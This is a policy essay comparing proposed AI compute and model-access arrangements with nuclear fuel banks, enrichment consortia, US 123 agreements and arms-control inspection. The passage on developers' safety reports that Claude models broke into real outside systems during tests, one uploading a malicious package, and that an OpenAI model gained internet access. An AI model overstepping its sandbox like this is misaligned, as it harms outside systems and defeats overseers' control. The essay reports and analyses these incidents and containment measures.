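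The rules about who releases the fuel are the most useful part of the design. The IAEA's director general decides on releases from both reserves, using criteria fixed in advance. The Russian reserve, 120 tonnes, is stored near the Siberian city of Angarsk, so Moscow could physically withhold it. The fuel in Kazakhstan is out of the large suppliers' reach.

The enrichment bond has no stockpile behind it. If the IAEA certifies that the recipient has met the conditions, the supplier must license the export. But Harvey notes that no court could punish a supplier that refused. The certificate would only make it harder for the supplier to pretend its reasons were not political.

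### What an AI reserve would need

An international body could keep a recent model at a data centre in a third country and start serving it to a state when the state's usual supplier cut off access. This would be safer than releasing the model's weights, which the state would have permanently and could train further. A nuclear fuel bank doesn't have this problem because it releases a fixed amount of uranium, which a reactor uses up.

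A reserve of 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, roughly twice what donors gave for the fuel bank. Suppose its model uses 100 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter, and the chips run at a quarter of the speed assumed for training. The reserve could produce about 430 billion tokens a day, or 43,000 for each of 10 million users. That is plenty for people who use a chatbot at work, but AI agents that run all day can need far more. Inspectors would have to watch the reserve too, since 10,000 H100s can also train models.

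A reserve of this kind would also go out of date much faster than one of uranium. Enriched uranium keeps for many years, but chips and models do not stay competitive for long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then after two years a state could train a model as good as the reserve's with one thirty-sixth of the original compute. Because an old model is less capable than the latest one, it is safer to place abroad but also a poor substitute. The host would therefore have to keep supplying new versions, which it could stop doing in a dispute. A reserve would protect a state well against a cut-off of weeks or months, but much less well against one of several years.

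Access is harder to guarantee when a model is cut off for safety reasons. The June order followed a report that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and a reserve copy would have had the same flaw. The body running the reserve would have had to either serve a model that its home government considered unsafe or deny access to the states that relied on the reserve.

One possible rule would let a host suspend a model on safety grounds only if the suspension also covered its own citizens. The suspension would end after two weeks unless an independent panel agreed to extend it. Under that rule, the United States could not have readmitted selected American organisations on 26 June while allies were still waiting. A host would find the rule hard to accept, because some models may be safe enough for a few vetted users but not for everyone.

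### Shared ownership: Eurodif and Urenco

A stake in the plant does not necessarily give a state stronger rights than a customer has. Iran is the usual example. In 1974 the shah lent $1 billion towards Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France with Belgian, Italian, Spanish and Iranian partners, in return for the right to buy 10 per cent of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. It never received any fuel, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

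Iran shared the blame with France. After the 1979 revolution, it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. Iran later changed its mind and demanded uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. A settlement at the end of 1991 returned $1.6 billion to Iran, covering the loan and interest. Iran has since used the episode to argue that it must enrich its own uranium.

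Iran also kept an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif through its atomic energy organisation, which owned 40 per cent of a company with a 25 per cent share. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that this stake gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to enriched uranium. By then France was also withholding the dividends, under UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. A state that bought a share in a foreign AI cluster would need a separate treaty right to a fixed amount of computing time, which the host could not override with domestic law.

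Eurodif worked better for its European partners. The IAEA group thought Eurodif had given them irrevocable security of supply, while France kept the sensitive technology to itself. Italy, which had taken a 23 per cent share, had to pay for more uranium than its shrunken nuclear programme needed.

Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s, shares control more evenly. It has a plant in each country. A joint committee of the three governments controls safeguards, secrecy, the transfer of technology and the location of major plants, and leaves business decisions to the company. When Urenco planned an American plant, the three governments first agreed with Washington how it could use their classified information.

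After a reorganisation in 1993, Urenco concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research in Germany. A country that left could keep running the plant on its territory, but would struggle to build new centrifuges alone. This division makes it harder for a partner to break out and gives each one a reason to stay on good terms with the others.

Partners in an AI cluster could divide responsibilities. One state might house the chips, another hold the keys for loading a model, and a third employ the training staff. No state could then easily run a forbidden job by itself. But any of them could stop permitted work, so each added partner would be another government able to cut off the rest.

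Sharing also spreads knowledge. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Eurodif avoided that risk by keeping the technology from its partners, but they then had to trust France to decide when to replace it. That decision would come up constantly in AI because world computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A joint cluster that bought no new chips would lose about nine-tenths of its share of the total in two years.

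A site that belongs to no single country might reduce the host's power. In 2008 Germany proposed an enrichment plant on land that a state would cede to the IAEA, with a technology supplier keeping its methods secret from the other owners. The G-77 objected that the IAEA should not administer a commercial company, and Harvey thought the idea a distant prospect. Russia chose an easier arrangement at Angarsk, setting up an enrichment company with Kazakh and Ukrainian firms as 10 per cent shareholders and keeping a permanent majority. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a Ukrainian claim to uranium from Siberia would have been of very little use.

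### Trusted partners and "managed dependence"

Allied governments began asking for firmer access within days of the June cut-off. At the G7 summit in Evian on 16 June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The partners could be countries or individual companies, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Ursula von der Leyen told the meeting that safe European use of the best models was in both sides' interest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*.

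EU and American officials discussed the scheme further, but Washington had made no commitments by 22 June (Chandler, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*, 2026). After the controls ended, Anthropic and the US government continued with plans to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Access is therefore wider than before but still depends on the department's permission.

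The American AI Exports Program could become a more formal channel. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) suggests that it may become an important part of how Washington deals with other countries on AI, though its shape was still unknown in August. The EU is preparing its side of such an arrangement. Lucilla Sioli, head of the European AI Office, said the EU's cybersecurity plan offers a blueprint for organising access and choosing trusted users (IAPP, *MEPs question Anthropic’s EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). She added that the plan should strengthen European security without making it dependent on frontier models.

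Australia has had a similar debate. Its signals intelligence agency negotiated access to Mythos to look for software flaws, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*. *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, proposes a broader policy. It recommends a technology agreement with Washington and memoranda with American developers on the terms of access. It would also make permission to build data centres in Australia conditional on access to the models that run there.

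The main argument for shared access is cost. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* argues that Australia can't afford to reach the frontier by itself and has few natural advantages, so it should try to influence how the United States shares models with its allies. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* disagrees, arguing that once AI runs government services, Australia is vulnerable if that AI can be switched off from abroad. It recommends that Australia reserve part of the capacity of foreign-owned data centres and build its own model, even if that model is some way behind the best.

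The data-centre condition is the most promising part of managed dependence because it gives the American side something to lose. The condition's value depends on which side could do without the other for longer. A developer can end access in an evening, while a data centre takes years to build and can't be moved. In a serious dispute Australia could seize the building, but without the weights and updates it would have only the chips. Those would still be very useful to a state with a national or open-weight model to run on them, so the two Australian positions are more compatible than they first appear.

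Leicht proposes that Europe offer American developers sites for data centres and a share in its industrial applications. In Leicht's view, the two sides would then need each other and neither could exploit the other. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Caffarra (2026) replies that such bargains deepen dependence, because whoever controls the model and the computing power will control the combined system and take most of the profit. Caffarra argues that European factories would become dependent in the way that European users of American cloud services already are.

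This is a strong objection to deals that give the host valuable data at the start and spread the recipient's benefits over many years. Once the developer has learned from the data, it needs the supplier less, so C falls while L keeps rising. A deal that renewed the flow of data or parts every year would be less vulnerable to this problem. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing stack and doubts that the continent needs frontier models. If it doesn't need them, a cut-off would also harm Europe less, and Europe would have less reason to pay for a guarantee.

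IPPR's *Locked in*, from November 2026, favours joint bargaining. Britain is unlikely to control a vital part of the AI supply chain by itself, but a group of middle powers that pooled their capabilities could become indispensable. The host would also find it harder to punish members one at a time, provided that they all agree to respond when it cuts off any one of them.

### Whether the places that keep training are safe

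All these arrangements depend on being able to trust the few remaining developers with the most advanced models, and in 2026 two of the leading developers had serious lapses. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions.

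OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

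On 20 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

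METR's conclusion is a problem for concentrated access, because safety that depends on limited capability disappears as models improve. National laboratories would not necessarily be safer. A smaller laboratory with less experience might make the same mistakes without noticing them, and most national programmes have no comparable public record to judge them by.

Defenders of concentration reply that a few sites are easier to inspect and correct. The IAEA group argued that, with a fixed budget, inspectors can watch each enrichment plant more closely if there are fewer plants. OpenAI's pause also shows how quickly one company can stop and change its procedures. Forty laboratories would each have to learn of the problem, accept that it affected them and make the same changes.

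Concentration means that one mistake can reach everyone. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance a year of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. If one developer serves 40 countries, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 40 get a flawed model. If each country has its own developer, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 55 per cent, but it is extremely unlikely that all of them are. The expected number of affected countries is 0.8 in both cases. Separate models avoid a simultaneous failure everywhere when a flaw does only local harm, such as bad medical advice. But having fewer developers is safer if a model could escape human control and cause harm across borders, because one flawed model may be enough to cause that harm.

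The advantage of a few sites also depends on whether outsiders can inspect them. According to IPPR, the United States has asked developers to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the main government bodies that test them. The nuclear record is also discouraging. In 2005 the United States, Russia and France all had enrichment plants outside IAEA safeguards, while the IAEA inspected those in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. If AI followed that pattern, the most capable sites would get the least scrutiny. A recipient that gave up training its own models would therefore have good reason to demand the right to inspect the host as well as use its models.

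### The power of the few who remain

Concentrated access would still be open to objection if models were safer, because a model that did exactly what its developer wanted would give the developer, or the government that controlled it, more power over everyone else. The host could read foreign ministries' requests unless technical protections that the ministries could check prevented it. It could also give foreign users a weaker version of the model, or use the best version against them. The Strategist notes that the US National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos for offensive operations against foreign adversaries, while an Australian agency had to negotiate for access to the same model for defence.

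Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* points out that the leading developers have great influence but must still obey the laws of their own countries, although superintelligence might change that. No comparable authority exists between states, so a foreign government that loses access has no court to turn to. Domestic law can make the imbalance worse, because the host's legislators answer to its own voters, not to the people abroad who depend on the service.

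Several competing hosts would give recipients alternatives, but would bring back some of the racing that concentration is meant to prevent. A single shared project would avoid the race but leave recipients with no other supplier, so its voting rules would matter a great deal. Urenco's three governments must agree unanimously before the company sells to a new outside country. A similar rule for an AI project would stop one member from giving a dangerous model to a friendly state, but would also let any member keep a rival out. The safer default for cut-offs is that service continues unless the members agree to stop it. A host would then have to persuade its partners before excluding a state, whereas otherwise the excluded state would have to find a government willing to argue for its return.

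## How an exception for one state becomes a claim by others

Some states will find hosted access insufficient and ask for their own large training clusters. The governments behind a compute regime will probably grant a few of these requests, starting with the states they trust most. Other states will then ask for the same treatment, and nuclear suppliers have found similar claims hard to refuse.

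### How a concession spreads

A supplier that has never shared a technology can refuse every applicant for the same reason. Once it makes an exception, it has to explain to each new applicant why that applicant is different. Often the real reason is that the supplier trusts the new applicant less, which few governments will accept from a partner.

Suppose each exception leads m other states to make a serious claim, and a share a of those claims succeed. Each success then prompts m more. If ma is below 1, one original exception eventually leads to an average total of

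1/(1 − ma)

exceptions, including itself. If each exception prompts two claims and a quarter of them succeed, the total is two. If 45 per cent succeed, it is ten. If ma is 1 or more, exceptions can spread until no state is left that wants one. These numbers are invented, and the formula overstates the spread where the same few neighbours respond to every exception.

Competition between suppliers weakens the conditions attached to reactor sales. A contract brings the supplying country decades of revenue, while every country shares the added risk of proliferation. Each supplier therefore has a reason to demand slightly less strict conditions than its rivals, and a buyer can use one offer to negotiate a better one. A supplier that insists on stricter conditions may lose the contract and be unable to impose any.

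### The Emirati clause

The United States makes nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements, under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing and agreed to buy its fuel abroad. The United States can cancel the agreement if the UAE breaks that promise, according to World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE*. The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin.

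American officials called these terms the "gold standard", but few other countries accepted them. Of the 26 agreements now in place, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

In return, the UAE got a promise of equal treatment. The White House told Congress in 2009 that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those in an American agreement with any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. A 1981 agreement with Egypt had a similar provision. Such a clause makes it easier for a country to accept strict terms first. It should also make the supplier firmer with the next customer, because the supplier will have to offer any concession to both countries.

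The UAE's first known complaint came after the United States and other powers reached a 2015 accord that let Iran enrich uranium. In CBS News' *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium*, Ed Royce, a senior congressman, said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position. The clause did not cover the Iran accord, which was not an American cooperation agreement, so the UAE had no legal claim. It objected because a rival had kept a right that the UAE had given up.

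### What Saudi Arabia obtained

Saudi Arabia never accepted the Emirati terms. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment (Congressional Research Service, *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that if Iran gets a nuclear weapon, Saudi Arabia will have to get one too. The United States and Saudi Arabia declared their negotiations on nuclear cooperation complete in November 2025 and signed an agreement in July 2026.

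The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia instead accepts a bilateral safeguards arrangement that covers only installations under the agreement, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Future Saudi plants outside the agreement would be subject to ordinary IAEA safeguards but not to these extra checks.

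The two countries will first spend two years studying whether enrichment would be commercially viable in Saudi Arabia. If the study supports enrichment, the United States might build and operate a plant there without giving Saudi staff access to the technology. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) says that cooperation could include enrichment up to 20 per cent, whereas most power reactors use fuel enriched to 5 per cent or less. If the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still pursue it after ten years, alone or with another country, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). Two side letters remain confidential.

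On 23 July President Trump wrote that there would be no enrichment and that approval of the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel (Axios' *Saudi Arabia nuclear deal hinges on Israel pact, Trump says* (2026)). The text sent to Congress on 24 August keeps the route to enrichment and does not mention the accords. As of 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, could still obstruct it.

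Competition among suppliers helped Saudi Arabia. PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* reports that the 30-year deal reserves the nuclear work for American companies. Supporters of the deal say China or Russia would otherwise have taken the contracts. Menton agrees that these rivals usually ask for fewer assurances, but says neither has shown much interest in selling enrichment technology. So the United States appears to have offered a possible route to enrichment to win the reactor contracts, and probably not to match a rival's offer of enrichment.

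The UAE now has a much stronger claim than in 2015, because this agreement is between the United States and a neighbour. Under the clause, it could ask for a similar study. It would have a better chance of a favourable result than Saudi Arabia, since it runs four power reactors and Saudi Arabia has none. By early December there were no reliable reports that it had formally asked. Ganapathy (2026), in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, does not expect the UAE to renegotiate at once, but thinks it and Turkey will react if Saudi Arabia starts to enrich.

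### What South Korea wants

South Korea compares itself with Japan, which has had long-term American consent to reprocess spent nuclear fuel since 1988. The United States originally had good reason to treat the two countries differently. In 1975 its National Security Council concluded that South Korea had begun to develop nuclear weapons, and Washington pressed Seoul to drop the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. In *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington's Nuclear Rules*, Kim (2026) traces how the American argument later changed.

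By 2013 Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, was saying that the United States no longer distrusted South Korea's intentions. The problem was the example a concession would set for countries such as Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Vietnam. A new agreement in 2015 still required American consent. American officials added that South Korea could safely buy enriched uranium on the world market. But between 2020 and 2024, South Korea's nuclear operator bought 32 per cent of its imported enriched uranium from Russia.

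Washington's position shifted in November 2025. In a joint fact sheet on the summit between Trump and President Lee Jae Myung, the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the limits of the existing agreement and US law. In January 2026, four US senators warned Trump that weaker terms for South Korea "would make it harder to hold the line on Saudi Arabia".

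Washington declared its negotiations with Saudi Arabia complete four days after the fact sheet, before the senators issued their warning. A report to Congress later that month suggested that Washington would allow some Saudi enrichment. The two decisions came so close together that their timing is not good evidence that either caused the other. A simpler explanation is that the administration behind both cared less about enrichment than its predecessors had.

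South Korea's response is better evidence that concessions spread. Four days after the Saudi signing, The Korea Times argued in an editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), that the deal strengthened South Korea's case. Noude (2026) reported in *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite* that Seoul wanted the same right to enrich. American officials had for years refused South Korea partly because of Saudi Arabia, which South Koreans could now cite in their own favour. With 26 reactors, South Korea would also find it much easier to pass a test of commercial viability.

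The talks have nevertheless moved slowly. Formal negotiations on the summit agreements opened in early June 2026. By July the working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing were in difficulty, according to *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* (유, 2026). The two sides were still discussing changes to their agreement in mid-September. In late October an American official in Seoul said the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). That fits the old American position that South Korea can buy its fuel instead of making it.

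South Korea differs from Japan in ways that still matter. In 2004 it emerged that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in small experiments that the government had not declared. The IAEA found no sign that the work had continued. Seoul also promised in a 1992 declaration with North Korea to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants. Some South Koreans now want their country to build nuclear weapons. Kim thinks Washington should judge such risks directly and stop relying on a general fear of precedent.

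### India's exemption

India, which never joined the NPT, received an exception from a whole group of suppliers. Its 1974 nuclear test had led exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group's rules barred most nuclear sales to states that did not put all their nuclear material under safeguards, except the five recognised nuclear powers. In September 2008, after an American campaign, the group's 45 members exempted India by name.

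In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept an Additional Protocol for the civilian side, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and tighten its export controls. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. The exemption brought more of India's programme under inspection, but it also gave India much of the trade that other states had earned by giving up nuclear weapons.

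Pakistan asked for the same exemption as India and did not get it. China then went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, saying they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the group. China had supplied Pakistan before India's exemption, but the exemption made it harder for the other members to object.

The argument resumed in 2016, when India and Pakistan applied to join the group. China wanted members to agree first on criteria for every state outside the NPT. A draft list followed, but critics thought it suited India better than Pakistan, and the members could not agree on it.

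### Naming countries or setting criteria

An exception for a named state is quick to grant and can account for things that are hard to measure, such as an alliance or a government's likely intentions. But an excluded state cannot do anything specific to qualify. Ganapathy calls the American treatment of Saudi Arabia arbitrary and warns that its drawbacks will become clear when friendships change, since a named state may keep its plants after it is no longer trusted.

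With criteria, every state can know what it must do to qualify for an exception. For AI, it might have to accept inspection, meet a security standard and stay under a limit on cluster size. A refused state can then improve its security or scale back its plans, and has less reason to see the refusal as an insult. But criteria are a poor measure of intentions, and neighbours may still fear a state that meets them all.

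Criteria can also be written so that only particular states meet them. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so only five countries can ever qualify. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology have included the Additional Protocol or a regional inspection arrangement, an alternative that suits Argentina and Brazil. Waivers also weaken criteria. A 2019 American law made the Additional Protocol a condition for sending a 123 agreement to Congress, unless the president first submitted a special report. The Trump administration submitted one for Saudi Arabia.

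How well naming countries limits the number of capable states depends on how many later claims succeed. Suppose governments either name ten states or adopt criteria that all 67 countries with sovereign AI projects could meet. If each state has one cluster, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of an undetected violation, the chance of at least one such violation in a year is 10 per cent for ten states and 49 per cent for 67. If each exception leads to an average of 0.5 more (ma = 0.5), the ten states eventually become 20 and the risk rises to 18 per cent. If ma is 0.85, they become 67, and the risk is the same as under the criteria.

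Named states may also get lighter inspection, as Saudi Arabia did. If that raised the chance of an undetected violation to 4 per cent at each of the 20 clusters, the chance of at least one would be 56 per cent, higher than for 67 clusters under strict criteria. These figures are again invented, but they suggest that governments should worry as much about the conditions of each exception as about the number of exceptions.

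### What a refused state could point to in AI

A state that was refused a large cluster could begin its case by citing the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At roughly a kilowatt for each H100 and its cooling, the campus could power about 5 million H100s, about a hundred times the basic cap that the withdrawn diffusion rule would have set for the UAE.

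In November 2025 the US Commerce Department also approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each allocation equals roughly 80,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. The refused state could also cite Japan's planned Noetra cluster, the 18 partners that the diffusion rule left almost unrestricted, and the fact that the United States and China would keep far more computing power than anyone else.

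The United States can answer such claims by pointing out that American companies are to run much of the Abu Dhabi campus and that the November approvals came with security and reporting requirements. A state that was refused access could reply that it would accept the same requirements. But the governments negotiated these deals case by case, so another state can't tell which promises decided the outcome, or whether investment in the United States counted for more than security.

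Precedents may also spread faster in AI. Ganapathy estimates that the Saudi nuclear project would take more than seven years to deliver anything, which leaves time to renegotiate. A state with a suitable data centre could install 10,000 chips within months of winning its claim.

Early members of a compute regime might ask for an equal-treatment clause like the UAE's. Promising equal terms for equal conditions would be safer, because a state could then claim another's larger compute allowance only by accepting the strictest inspection and security that any holder of that allowance had accepted.

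### An illustration with three states

The following rule and states are invented to illustrate how criteria would work. Under the rule, a state may own a large training cluster if it meets four conditions:

- It declares all its AI chips and gives inspectors continuous access.
- Its site passes an independent test of security against theft of model weights.
- Its clusters together have no more than the computing power of 10,000 H100s.
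- Inspectors have not found it hiding chips or training runs in the past ten years.

| State | Cluster it wants | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Conditions it fails | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich ally of the main chip supplier | 60,000 H100s, with a military section closed to inspectors | 48 days | Inspection and size | Refused unless it opens the site and reduces the cluster |
| Non-aligned state with a small budget | 8,000 H100s | About a year | Security | Approved once the site passes the test |
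| State with a hostile neighbour and no protector | 10,000 H100s | 289 days | None | Approved |

A list of named countries would probably have produced nearly the opposite result, with the ally approved and the other two refused. The ally's case is the hardest test of the rule's legitimacy. If the supplier gives the ally a higher limit because of the alliance, the other states will conclude that the criteria apply only to them. If the supplier refuses, it may damage an alliance it needs to enforce the regime.

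The non-aligned state has the most to gain, because it knows exactly what to fix. Other members could help pay for better security, which would also lower the risk that a thief copies a model from the site.

The state with a hostile neighbour meets every condition yet has the strongest motive to cheat, which is the main weakness of criteria. Governments could lower the size limit for everyone, which would give them more warning without singling out any state. Reviewing more years of each state's record would help only against states that have already been caught. Under a ten-year rule for nuclear work, South Korea would have failed until 2014 because of its undeclared experiments, and passed since.

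The size limit would also have to fall as training requires less compute. After a year at the sixfold rate, governments would have to cut it to about 1,700 H100s to keep the original warning time. They could reduce the resentment by writing the rule as a minimum breakout time, with an agreed method for calculating it, so that every state knew from the start that its allowance would shrink. A government that had just bought 10,000 chips would still be reluctant to switch most of them off.

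## When states stay in an agreement and when they leave

A government that has to switch off chips it has paid for, or that fears losing a hosted model, may ask whether the agreement is still worth keeping. It can compare what it gets as a member with what it could expect from a breakout, meaning a dash for the forbidden result. It stays as long as

value of membership ≥ (1 − d) × value of a successful breakout + d × value of being caught

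Here d is the chance that others catch the state in time to stop it. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 30 to the state and being caught is worth −20, where 0 is the value of having no agreement and no penalties. The right-hand side is then 30 − 50d.

If an inspected national cluster makes membership worth 8, the state stays only if d is at least 0.44. A state with hosted access has no large cluster, so it would have to build one first, which gives others longer to notice. If that raises d to 0.6, the right-hand side is zero, and the state stays as long as membership is worth anything.

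If a state fears a cut-off, that value can fall below zero. Suppose the hosted service is worth 6 to the state while it works, and a cut-off is worth −12 because ministries and hospitals have come to depend on the service. If the state thinks the probability of a cut-off is c, membership is worth 6(1 − c) − 12c, or 6 − 18c, so the state leaves when it thinks c is greater than one in three.

The figures are invented, but they help to compare the ways a regime could make leaving less attractive. For the national cluster, the least d at which the state stays changes as follows:

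| Change | Least d needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Membership is worth 15 instead of 8 | 0.30 |
| Being caught is worth −40 instead of −20 | 0.31 |
| Being caught is worth 0, because nobody responds | 0.73 |
| A successful breakout is worth 60 instead of 30 | 0.65 |

The value of d depends on both inspections and other governments' responses. If inspectors detect nine violations in ten but governments respond effectively only half the time, d is 0.45, barely enough to keep the state in. Cheaper training also lowers d, because a faster run leaves less time to respond. If d fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the right-hand side would rise to 10, and a cluster worth 8 would no longer be enough reason to stay.

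### What the condition leaves out

The condition treats a state as a single decision-maker with two options. But governments change, and ministries disagree about what membership is worth. A state can also leave openly without breakout, or publicly break a few limits to get better terms.

The condition also assumes that a state is safe if it complies. Suppose instead there is a chance f that others will punish it anyway, because they misread the evidence or want to overthrow its government. The value of membership then falls from 8 to 8 − 28f. With d at 0.5, the state needs membership to be worth at least 5, so it leaves if it estimates f at more than about 11 per cent. North Korea has cited Libya as an example of this risk. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programme in 2003 and was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO intervened in a civil war.

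Finally, the supplier can end the bargain even if the recipient has complied. A host can withdraw its models, as the United States briefly did in June 2026, or a sponsor can reimpose sanctions. More inspection of the recipient would not prevent either.

### Inspection that reveals too much

Raising d usually means letting inspectors see more, which can make membership less attractive. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much military information that the monitoring side would rather exploit it than keep the deal.

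In their model, one state may secretly try to arm, and the other may respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. A deal saves both sides these costs, and the monitoring side can share the savings as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a discount for future benefits, the potential cheat complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer and later withdraw. G is how much better off the state would be if it were newly armed than if it were punished, and k is the cost of trying.

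With λ at 0.1, S at 10, G at 80 and k at 1, monitoring has to catch at least two-thirds of attempts. No deal would be possible if the state could safely open itself to monitoring only up to τ = 0.6. If its limit were 0.8, any level of monitoring between two-thirds and 0.8 would work.

In the model, a strong temptation to cheat does not by itself rule out a deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of monitoring would always be acceptable to both sides. A deal can fail because inspectors might also see other secrets.

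Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Iraq may also have obstructed inspections because of Iran. The American team that searched the country after the invasion reported that Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

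Agreements between the great powers fit the theory too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but governments agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so these cases were important, though this one obstacle may not have caused all of that spending.

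The danger of inspecting an AI cluster depends heavily on what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier to accept where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country. Inspectors at a commercial data centre in such a country would find few secrets apart from trade secrets. If a cluster also processes intelligence files for a secretive government, its owner might refuse the same inspections without intending any forbidden run. Such an owner would find hashes and coarse power readings easier to accept.

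### Technologies with many uses

Later research on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, adds that some technologies make this problem much worse than others. One property that matters is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is everywhere, each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets. A comparison of 24 technologies found this pattern:

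| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: agreements with many possible forms of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access for inspectors |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

The comparison relies on researchers' judgments about each technology, and some of the technologies without agreements are fairly new. But it offers a good explanation of why states have accepted such intrusive nuclear inspections. A reprocessing plant does one specialised job, so inspecting it closely reveals little about the country's conventional weapons or its banks.

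AI in general is similar to drones and cyber weapons, because the same chips can run a hospital's model or a military one. Large training clusters are a more promising target for an agreement, because there are few of them and the most advanced AI chips are a tiny share of all high-end chips. A cluster that only trained models would be much more like a nuclear reprocessing plant than a drone.

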